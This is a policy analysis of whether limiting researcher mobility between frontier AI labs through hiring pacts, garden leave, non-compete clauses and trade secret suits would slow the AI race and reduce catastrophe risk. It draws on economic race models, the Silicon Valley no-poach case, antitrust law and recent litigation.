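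Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, extra resources can reduce the risk of catastrophe, because a firm can use them to do more safety work as well as to move faster, while above that number they increase the risk. Firms above the critical number also race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

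A hiring pact removes almost nothing from the industry, since a researcher who cannot move from Google to OpenAI keeps working at Google with the same chips. The pact only keeps people at their current labs, so in this model it matters mainly if it changes the number of firms. It could lower that number, because a lack of experienced staff keeps newcomers out, or raise it, because researchers who cannot join a rival may start companies.

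Garden leave and non-compete clauses are different because they can keep people out of frontier work for months. Suppose 10% of 5,000 technical staff changed labs each year and each had to wait six months. About 250 people, or 5% of the total, would be idle at any time. AGI would arrive a little later, but the risk of catastrophe would be lower only if there were more firms than the critical number.

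Nobody has established which side of that number today's industry is on. The best clue is that some lab leaders publicly warn of catastrophe while investing billions in development, behavior that UChicago Harris says the model helps explain. If they are racing even though they expect to end up worse off, the industry is already above the critical number. Keeping researchers idle would then reduce the risk, and anything that left labs with more money would increase it.

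A fixed pool of resources also can't represent how moving researchers can increase the industry's total stock of usable know-how. When a researcher leaves, the lab usually keeps most of what that person knew, in colleagues' heads and in its files, whereas a firm that spends a dollar no longer has it.

### Why labs hurry in the first place

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the strongest reason to doubt that slowing the spread of know-how would calm the race. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research during the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year earlier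 than a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race, but a head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
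| Three labs, and a head start does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same research share for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The difference between 18 and 69 months comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for waiting. Gan measures danger as a hazard that builds up over the takeoff period, and calculates how far one more month of delay must reduce it before a racing lab will accept the delay:

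required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which a lab discounts later income (0.25%), κ is the value of a month's head start in the contest (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5). With three labs, this comes to 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the labs together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. Most of the difference comes from the contest, and the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

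Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead, and extra research no longer improves a lab's odds of winning. Each lab also bears all the danger that its research adds, because that research advances every lab's capability together. The labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. This supports the argument for openness in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

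Researchers who change labs spread some of their old lab's know-how, after a delay. If a lab expects some of its staff to take a discovery to rivals within months, the discovery gives it a shorter head start, so it has less reason to rush. If, for illustration, researchers' moves halved every head start, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 49%, and a restraint that stopped those moves would bring it back to 75%. The true effect is probably much smaller, since know-how also spreads in other ways and a restraint would stop only some moves.

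This argument is weaker for hiring than for publication. A published finding reaches everyone, while a researcher who moves joins one lab, often a rich or successful one, and stops working for the old one. If most moves are towards the leader, they lengthen its head start. Gan also assumes that the shared frontier advances with the labs' average research, so that combining their discoveries makes nobody faster. In reality, combining discoveries would almost certainly speed up research. The Italian firms that hired displaced inventors, for example, later filed more patents. Moves between labs may therefore reduce the reward for hurrying while allowing every lab to go faster with the same effort.

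The model also leaves out foreign rivals. Published findings would reach them immediately, and a researcher who moves abroad would take know-how to developers not bound by domestic rules. Restricting only moves abroad might therefore be easier to justify than restricting moves between American labs, though Gan does not examine either.

The numbers depend heavily on assumptions. Gan assumes that each lab keeps the same research share throughout and spends 5% of its computing power on safety, and leaves out income from customers during the takeoff. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If that risk were 25%, a common rule would still reduce it to about 4%, but the contest would account for 44% of the improvement on average, down from 65%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs would not choose the research share that Gan assumes, however strong the contest.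 In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

The results of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan can both be right. Being ahead gives a lab room for caution, but the chance of getting ahead gives it a reason to hurry. Making leads last longer strengthens both effects. As long as the top labs are nearly level, the reason to hurry probably matters more. Restraining competition for talent would make more sense once one lab was clearly ahead and had bound itself to use its lead for safety.

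Even then, the benefit would be limited if the leader slowed down alone. In Gan's model, when one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution.

A hiring pact on its own would not limit how fast any company develops AI. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from going faster as it did before.

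### Whether bidding for staff adds to the pressure

Supporters of restraint can still argue that the bidding itself makes labs reckless. High pay forces a lab to raise more money, investors then expect revenue, and the lab releases models sooner to satisfy them. A lab that has just lost well-known researchers may also rush out a model to prove it can still compete. Each step is plausible, but little evidence ties any of them to researchers' pay.

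*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, comes closest to addressing this question. It lists access to the best talent among the rewards of being first, alongside market share, data and the power to set industry standards. A lab may therefore race partly because success attracts researchers. If researchers could not move, a better model would attract fewer of them, and labs would have less reason to race. They would still race for the commercial rewards, which are probably a much stronger motive.

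The race may also be mainly a cause of the bidding for talent rather than a result of it. Meta made its enormous offers in 2025, when it was trying to catch up, and its new unit's first models did not appear until the following spring. Losing staff can also slow a lab, because others have to take over their unfinished work. There seems to be no documented case of a lab bringing a release forward because a rival had hired its people.

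In 2025, Meta reportedly made offers of $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. Twenty such hires would cost $1.5 billion a year, enough to matter to any lab that depends on investors. But much of this pay is stock, which takes no cash from the lab. Stock instead gives researchers and managers a personal incentive to make the company look successful before it lists its shares. A hiring restraint would leave that incentive in place for everyone who stayed.

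Restraint might even speed up the race by saving the labs money. When they give extra pay to a researcher who would have worked at some frontier lab anyway, they have less to spend on chips. A hiring pact that kept pay down would leave them more to spend, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner.

The labs could spend the savings on safety instead, although nothing in a hiring pact would require it. Gan calculates that if every lab doubled the share of its computing power that goes to safety, from 5% to 10%, the risk would fall from 75% to 67.5%. The labs would cancel part of the benefit by raising their capability research from 50% to 59% in response to the lower danger.

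No study has tracked how frontier labs use money they save on pay. *A Spanner in the Works*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, examines how companies in general adjust their mix of labor and capital when workers cannot move freely, and treats the effect on production as theoretically ambiguous. Studies of non-compete clauses offer more direct evidence on investment.

### What non-compete clauses did to investment and invention

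Many American states have changed how readily their courts enforce non-compete clauses. Economists can therefore compare how companies and inventors in those states changed with how they changed in states where the law stayed the same. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) did this with employment histories from LinkedIn. When enforcement became stricter, fewer people left their jobs, established companies that relied on knowledge workers invested more in physical capital, and fewer new companies entered their industries. ProMarket reported that, in an earlier version of the study, job moves within an industry fell by 12% and the entry of new companies in knowledge-intensive sectors fell by 18%.

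These findings point in opposite directions for AI. Physical capital at a frontier lab means chips and data centers, so more of it would probably speed up development. Fewer new companies would mean fewer competitors, which lowers the risk in both Gan's model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used all the state law changes between 1991 and 2014 and found a different effect on investment. When noncompetes became easier to enforce, companies invested more in intangible assets, such as research and development, but no more in physical ones. So it is unclear whether labs under a restraint would buy more chips or fund more research. Either would be bad for safety if the money went into capabilities.

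An average tightening of the law still reduced a state's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by 16% to 18%, and the effect lasted at least ten years. The most important patents fell at least as much as the rest. Patents also fell in pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where firms patent almost every new idea, which suggests that companies were inventing less, not just keeping more inventions secret. Patents that built on other companies' knowledge fell twice as much as those that did not, as one would expect if inventors were carrying less know-how between firms.

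Johnson and colleagues estimate that patents in a typical technology would fall by 23% if every state tightened its law by the average amount, compared with 18.4% if a single state did so. The losses were therefore not just a shift of research to other states.

Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also find that stricter enforcement reduces innovation, especially the most novel kind. In a later summary, they report that company patents fell by about 14% within five years and the share of inventors changing employers fell by 31%. Patents fell by 32% in young technical fields, including much of software, compared with 13% in older ones. Unlike Jeffers, they found little change in the number of new businesses. Most of the loss came from established companies, which suggests that restraint could slow the leading labs as well as their challengers.

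Two narrower studies that Johnson and colleagues discuss reached different conclusions about the kind of research companies still do under stricter enforcement. Conti, using law changes in Texas and Florida, found that stricter enforcement led companies to take on riskier projects. Xiao found that makers of medical devices built more on existing knowledge and explored less. Less exploration might make the next AI model easier to predict and prepare for, while riskier projects would make that harder.

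If the main need is more time, slower invention is a reason to favor restraint. If restraint slowed capability research by 16%, in line with the fall in patents, progress that would have taken 18 months would take a little over 21. In Gan's model, when labs halve their capability research, the takeoff lengthens from 18 to 22 months and the risk falls from 75% to about 66%. This gives a rough idea of how much three or four extra months could reduce the risk, although patents are a crude measure of progress in AI.

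But a general restraint would also slow safety research, because safety researchers learn from people who change labs. Gan finds that if safety work produced a quarter less knowledge each month, the risk would rise from 75% to 89%. A restraint that slowed safety and capabilities research by similar amounts could therefore leave the public worse off, even though capable AI arrived later. Exempting safety researchers would avoid part of this loss if labs could separate safety know-how from the know-how of the people who train the models.

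The studies may also understate how much a new restraint would change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where non-compete clauses are almost entirely unenforceable. Most of the law changes behind these estimates made an existing restriction somewhat stronger or weaker. Introducing an effective restriction in California would be a much larger change, and its effects on invention might not be proportionally larger.

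## Judging whether a hiring pact between rival labs would hold

Since California courts rarely enforce non-compete clauses, labs there might agree not to hire one another's staff. No American court would enforce that pact either, because antitrust law forbids it, so it would last only while each lab expected to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

A hiring pact between rival labs is more likely to hold under five conditions. It has few members, so each can watch the others. Members notice breaches quickly. They have a usable punishment that hurts the offender. No strong company outside the pact is free to hire from all of them. They also expect to compete for many more years, since the threat of future punishment does little to deter a lab that thinks the contest is almost over.

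### A worked example

Suppose that raiding a rival's team gives a lab a one-time gain of 10, and that the pact is worth 3 a year to it through lower pay and fewer disrupted projects. If the lab raids, the others raid back and the pact ends for good. The lab values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit today, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. The future pact is then worth

3 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 27

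A raid would cost the lab 27 to gain 10, so it keeps the pact.

Now suppose each lab sees a 40% chance every year that the race will end, either because one lab pulls decisively ahead or because AI takes over the research and individual researchers stop mattering. The discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the pact's future value falls to 3 × 0.54 ÷ 0.46, or about 3.5, which is too little to stop the lab from raiding.

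With these payoffs, the pact breaks down if the chance of the race ending in any given year is above about 15%, so that the race lasts less than about seven years on average. At 40%, the average is two and a half years.

| Change to the example | Gain from a raid | Value of the future pact | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 27 | Yes |
| 10% yearly chance that the race ends | 10 | 12.8 | Yes |
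| 40% yearly chance that the race ends | 10 | 3.5 | No |
| An outsider keeps hiring from the members, so the pact is worth only 1 a year | 10 | 9 | No |
| The raid brings over a whole team | 30 | 27 | No |

A fixed end date would make a pact harder to sustain than an uncertain one. In the last year, labs have no future cooperation to lose, so they all poach each other's researchers. Because they expect this, they have no reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. But the value of researchers' know-how may fall quickly, so any restraint based on it ought to expire. A pact with regular reviews would probably last longer than one with a closing date.

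The payoffs are invented, and real labs' payoffs would differ from one another. A pact is worth most to a lab that is losing people. Anthropic hires far more researchers than it loses, so it would give up many recruits and get little protection. It would need some other reason to join, such as a belief that the pact made AI safer.

### The Silicon Valley pact

From about 2005 to 2009, seven companies had a set of agreements not to recruit each other's staff. Employees later sued, and in August 2014 Judge Lucy Koh of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out much of the evidence, including executives' emails, in her *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements*.

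There were six agreements, each between two companies. Steve Jobs, then an executive at the film studio Pixar as well as head of Apple, made the first with George Lucas of Lucasfilm. Apple then reached agreements with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google reached agreements with the chipmaker Intel and the software company Intuit. Collins's *High Tech Employees "No Poach" Antitrust Litigation* reprints the Justice Department's account, in which Apple and Adobe had an agreement by May 2005 and Google and Intel had one by September 2007.

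The agreements banned "cold calling", which means approaching another company's employee who has not applied for a job. They covered every kind of job in every location and had no end date. According to the Justice Department, the agreement between Google and Intuit restricted only Google.

Adobe joined largely because it feared losing staff to Apple. Its chief executive, Bruce Chizen, first proposed a pact covering only senior staff. Jobs answered that Apple's recruiters would then feel free to approach everyone else at Adobe, and Chizen gave in at once. He had told colleagues that without a deal, Jobs would go after Adobe's best Mac developers "just to prove a point".

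The chief executives policed the pact themselves. When Google tried to recruit from the team behind Apple's Safari browser, Steve Jobs told Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that hiring even one of them would mean war. In 2007 Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple employee. Google fired the recruiter within the hour, as an example to others, and Schmidt apologized. Schmidt also promised Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, to fire any recruiter who called Intel employees.

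Some complaints were apparently mistaken. In 2006 Jobs heard that Google's phone software group was recruiting heavily from Apple's iPod team. Google's recruiting director investigated and found no breach.

In practice the restraint covered much more than cold calling. Google asked Jobs for permission to hire an Apple engineer, Jean-Marie Hullot, for a planned engineering center in Paris, and Jobs agreed. Google then asked about four of Hullot's former colleagues, three of whom had already left Apple. Jobs objected, and Google abandoned the center.

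Close ties between the companies helped them settle such matters. Bill Campbell chaired Intuit's board, sat on Apple's and advised Google, while Otellini was a director of Google. The executives also tried to avoid leaving evidence. Otellini called his arrangement with Schmidt a handshake that he did not want widely known, and Schmidt preferred to tell competitors about Google's do-not-call list verbally, to avoid creating a paper trail for a lawsuit.

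Two companies refused to join. Jobs asked Edward Colligan, who ran the phone maker Palm, to agree that Apple and Palm would not hire each other's employees, and threatened to sue Palm over patents if he declined. Colligan replied that the proposal was wrong and probably illegal, and that neither company should dictate where people work.

Facebook's refusal hurt Google more. By 2007 Google was so worried about losing people to Facebook that it promised a counteroffer within one hour to any employee with a Facebook offer. In March 2008 it discovered that Facebook was cold-calling the engineers who kept Google's services running. Google's recruiting director suggested asking Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, for a mutual do-not-call agreement. He also suggested extra pay for the engineers and an all-out effort to hire away Facebook's staff. Campbell wanted a truce, but Facebook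 would not agree to one.

In 2010, after losing many more people to Facebook, Google raised the base salary of all its salaried employees by 10% and gave everyone a $1,000 bonus. Its head of personnel said that start-ups lacked the cash to match the raise. Facebook was outside the pact, and its hiring forced Google into the kind of general pay rise that the pact had helped it avoid.

The government ended the pact, and the records do not show any member breaking away. The Justice Department investigated in 2009 and 2010 and settled with six of the companies, which accepted a five-year ban on agreements that restrict competition for employees. The department sought no compensation for the employees, so they sued. Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million, which the judge rejected as too low, given that the employees' expert estimated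 their lost pay at more than $3 billion. A later settlement closed the case.

### How the AI labs differ

The Silicon Valley companies kept their pact for years without a court to enforce it, so a similar pact among AI labs could hold in principle. The number of labs is no obstacle, because five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) employ most of the American researchers whom such a pact would target.

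Outsiders would be a bigger problem than they were in 2008, when Facebook did serious damage despite being a young company with far less money than Google. An AI lab outside a pact could be as rich as Meta. Researchers could also start their own companies, as David Silver did, and Chinese developers would remain free to recruit. The pact would need a rule from the start on whether buying a start-up full of another member's former staff counted as a raid.

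The threat of retaliatory hiring would also deter some labs more than others. Steve Jobs could frighten Adobe because Apple had the money and the appeal to take its best people. A lab that is losing staff to Anthropic can't do much harm by threatening to recruit in return, since few of Anthropic's people seem to want to leave. The pact would therefore be weakest against Anthropic, which would gain the most from breaking it.

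The Silicon Valley companies also had an easy way to repair a breach. Google could blame a recruiter, fire that person and stay in the pact. If the pact had collapsed at the first violation, it would not have lasted a year. AI labs would find it harder to repair a breach this way, because a lab that offers someone tens of millions of dollars a year can hardly say that its leaders did not know.

A single hire may also be worth more than it seems. Alan Eustace, a senior Google executive, warned that losing a few very good people could inspire many others to follow. This happened on a small scale after John Jumper left Google DeepMind. When one recruit may bring a team, the temptation to raid is closer to 30 than to 10.

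The biggest difference is probably how long the companies expect to compete. Apple and Google had no reason to think that one year's recruits would settle their rivalry for good. Some leaders of AI labs believe the next few years could settle theirs, and leaders who believe this have little reason to fear that rivals will poach their staff after that. A hiring pact would therefore be most likely to fail near a breakthrough, when supporters of restraint would most want it to hold.

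### Hires are visible, research is not

Other labs usually learn of a prominent hire within days. Even less prominent moves leave public traces, which Zeki Data used to compile its figures. But outsiders can't easily see who made the first approach, which they would need to know to check a ban on cold calling. Google had to run an internal investigation to answer one of Jobs's complaints. A ban on hiring would be much easier to check, but labs would also have to turn away people who applied on their own initiative, which Colligan objected to.

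Quick discovery matters because a lab that can hide one raid can carry out more. In the worked example, a lab raids once a year until the others find out, and gains 10 each time. In today's terms, two raids gain it 19 but lose it 24.3 in future benefits, so it does better by keeping to the pact. If it can carry out three raids, it gains 27.1 and loses 21.9, so it does better by breaking the pact. A pact that would hold if raids were discovered at once therefore fails if they stay hidden until the third one.

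Progress in research is far easier to hide. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm continues whatever its rival does if the danger is low compared with the profits, but if the danger is high, it wants to stop provided its rival does too.

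If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go past the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the other keeps racing, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, even though each would prefer that both stop.

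How long a delay is too long depends on how dangerous racing is. In one numerical example, with the model's unit of time read as a year, racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster each year, and endless racing can sustain itself only if firms take more than 15 years on average to learn that a rival has stopped. If the rate of danger were about half as high, the limit would fall to roughly five years. At any lower rate, the firms would race however quickly they saw each other stop.

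Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. Somewhat faster monitoring can then be worse than slow monitoring, at least when firms trust each other this little, because each is tempted to wait for proof before it stops. If news takes three years to arrive, two firms that are both willing to stop can still do so on an agreed date, since waiting for proof would mean three more years of danger. Once the delay drops below about two years and four months, each prefers to wait and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is under about seven months.

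A firm in that model cannot restart once it has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, which is closer to how a pact among labs would work. Both firms keep pace with safety research and threaten to race forever if either speeds up. When the danger is low, the firms race even if hidden progress is detected very quickly. When the danger is moderate, the threat works only if detection is fast enough. When it is high enough, the firms can hold back however long detection takes. The paper suggests placing outside evaluators inside the labs, such as staff from the nonprofit METR, to speed up detection.

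Lab leaders describe a similar difficulty. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

A hiring pact avoids much of the monitoring problem because rivals can see each other's hiring. But it would do little to slow the race itself, because labs could keep their promises on hiring while training stronger models in secret. In Gan's model, the speed of that research drives the risk. Secret research could also cause the pact to collapse. A lab that suspected a rival was months from a decisive advance would expect the race to end soon, and might poach staff while new recruits could still help.

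### What antitrust law forbids

American law prohibits hiring pacts that serve no wider joint project. The Justice Department judged the Silicon Valley agreements illegal per se, and the companies settled with their employees before the court ruled on whether that strict standard applied. The companies argued that the agreements had supported their joint projects, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no document connecting the two. A safety motive would probably not rescue a pact between AI labs. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' association, which had claimed that competitive bidding endangered the public. He also points out that the firm commitments, notification duties, verification and penalties that would make a joint pause work would also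 prove that the labs had an agreement. Enforcing a hiring pact creates the same problem. When Google fired its recruiter and apologized to Apple, it kept the pact alive but also supplied evidence for the later lawsuit.

A statute could remove most of this obstacle. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that labs obeying a legal duty to stop development at set thresholds would not be conspiring, and a law requiring limits on hiring should have the same effect. It could also let the government punish breaches, so that the pact no longer depended on the labs' patience. Official clearance would achieve less. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, could say when they would weigh a safety agreement's benefits against its harms. But state attorneys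 general could still sue, and employees could sue for three times their losses. Without a new law, the most defensible version is probably a narrow promise attached to a real joint project. For example, two labs that test each other's models, a form of cooperation Felstead discusses, might agree not to recruit the testers while the work lasts, which would leave almost all competition for researchers untouched.

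### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord therefore includes all five labs that a hiring pact would most need.

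The companies promised to monitor what their models can do during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor to test them, and set up a board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. They also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. None of the reported terms covers hiring, pay or researchers' freedom to change jobs.

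The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee it. He also said the companies would police each other, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The reported terms include no penalty for a company that breaks the accord. The auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals may learn little from them about hidden progress. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

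If the accord included a hiring clause, the right labs would be members and breaches would be visible, but there would still be no penalty, and start-ups and Chinese developers would remain outside. The clause would also expose the signatories to antitrust suits. Because the accord creates no legal duties, a lab that refused to hire a rival's researcher could not claim that the law required the refusal. The accord does say that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. If Congress did so, it could add hiring limits with legal penalties, and the labs would then be obeying a statute rather than a pact.

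## Choosing between trade secret suits, garden leave and non-compete clauses

A lab that cannot trust its rivals to keep a hiring pact can still restrain its own departing researchers. It can sue over stolen trade secrets, pay people not to work for some months (garden leave), or enforce a non-compete clause that keeps them from joining competitors. Each option applies to one departure at a time, and none needs a rival's consent. How much a lab can do with them depends heavily on where the researcher works, and above all on whether they work in California.

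### What a trade secret suit has to prove

The main federal trade secret law in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Sarah Tishler, a litigator, explains how it applies to AI companies in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* and related posts. To win a suit, a company must show that the information was a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. Protection lasts until the secret gets out, which may take only months for a training method.

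Trade secret law works best against people who take files. An engineer who copies source code to a private account leaves a record, and the company can say exactly what it lost. The law is much harder to enforce against people who use what they remember. A memorized recipe can still count as a trade secret, but the old employer will seldom find out that a former researcher has passed it on. General skill belongs to the person who acquired it, even at the company's expense. Most of the judgment that makes senior researchers valuable is probably skill of this kind, so a suit can do little to stop them from taking it to a competitor.

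Some American states let a company argue that a former employee who takes a similar job will inevitably use its trade secrets, even if she doesn't intend to. California's courts reject this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-compete clauses. A company suing in California has to prove that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used a secret, not just that she possesses it.

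### xAI's suits against a former engineer and OpenAI

According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. xAI sued one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. In September it won a temporary order that required him to hand over devices and accounts. The order also barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

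Li also faced a criminal investigation. FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count. Li refused to answer many of xAI's questions because the answers might help prosecutors, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let him refuse on a question-by-question basis.

xAI's separate suit against OpenAI failed. Lin dismissed it in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. She gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint and refused its request for a six-month pause to investigate. On June 15 she dismissed the case for good. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) gives her reasons: xAI had not shown that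 OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

Lin also found that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This matters for the spread of know-how because job interviews are reportedly the most common way technical details leak among Chinese labs. An American lab can apparently ask a candidate how her team worked with little legal risk if it does not ask for anything confidential.

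xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. Since he never started work there, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had put his alleged haul to use. For anyone worried about dangerous know-how, though, the order against Li was the more useful result. It came within weeks, while the suit against OpenAI took nine months to fail.

If the suit had survived, xAI would have had to prove that its secrets had shaped one of OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden compares this with older software cases. A court let the design software company Autodesk proceed with its claim after Autodesk pointed out that a rival's product had the same peculiar bugs as its own. WeRide, a self-driving car company, won a preliminary injunction against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the start-up's driving abilities in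 ten weeks. The start-up had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide.

A language model offers fewer such clues. Labs release better models every few months, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence that a lab used a rival's secrets, and even a model's developers cannot reliably trace an ability to a particular piece of code. A trade secret suit can deter crude theft, but it will rarely stop a lab from benefiting from what a recruit has learned.

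### Apple's suit, and whether the threat deters lawful moves

Apple's suit against OpenAI concerns consumer devices, not model training, but it has produced the more intrusive orders. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, in July 2026, and all three deny the allegations. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices.

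Later that month the court ordered OpenAI to tell Apple more about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). The trial is set for July 19, 2027, a year after Apple sued, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). A frontier lab would release several new models in that time, so a court's early orders matter more than its final judgment.

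On November 27 OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's secrets by rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). OpenAI also says that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then prevents them from separating work files from private ones when they leave. It argues that Apple can therefore accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*, 2026). Apple denies the counterclaims and says its case is about deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident.

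If OpenAI is right, the threat of a suit could deter people who have taken nothing. OpenAI says that 400 people have moved from Apple, which suggests that fear has not stopped many, though some may have moved before Apple sued anyone. Nobody has counted those who stayed. Suits are harder on employees than on large companies, which can easily afford the legal bills, whereas Li lost a job before any trial. A defendant can recover legal fees if a company sued in bad faith, but courts rarely award them. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to such suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees. The deterrent may therefore grow even if most of the suits fail.

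### Garden leave at Google DeepMind

Garden leave keeps a researcher away from rivals whether or not she has taken anything. Google DeepMind uses it for some of its UK staff. In April 2025 former employees told Business Insider that six-month terms were common, including for some people who had worked on Gemini, and that senior researchers had received one-year terms. heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* adds that the length depends partly on how long the person has worked there and how important she is to the company. Legally, the terms are non-compete clauses, but they work as garden leave because DeepMind keeps paying the person's salary after she leaves.

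Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, made the practice public in March 2025. He wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair", asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). He called the practice an abuse of power and urged them not to sign. De Freitas was hardly a neutral witness, since he worked for a competitor and some of the same people were asking him for jobs. But a former employee similarly complained to Business Insider that few companies will hire someone who cannot start for a year, which is "forever in AI". Google replied that its contracts are in line with market standards and that it uses non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

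The comparison with market standards is fair for finance, where hedge funds and trading firms often keep leavers on paid leave for six months or a year, and sometimes longer. A trading strategy stops making money once competitors copy it, so a firm has good reason to pay whoever devised it to stay away until it is out of date. The same leave does more damage to an AI researcher's skills than to a trader's, because markets work much the same way after a year, while AI models advance by several generations.

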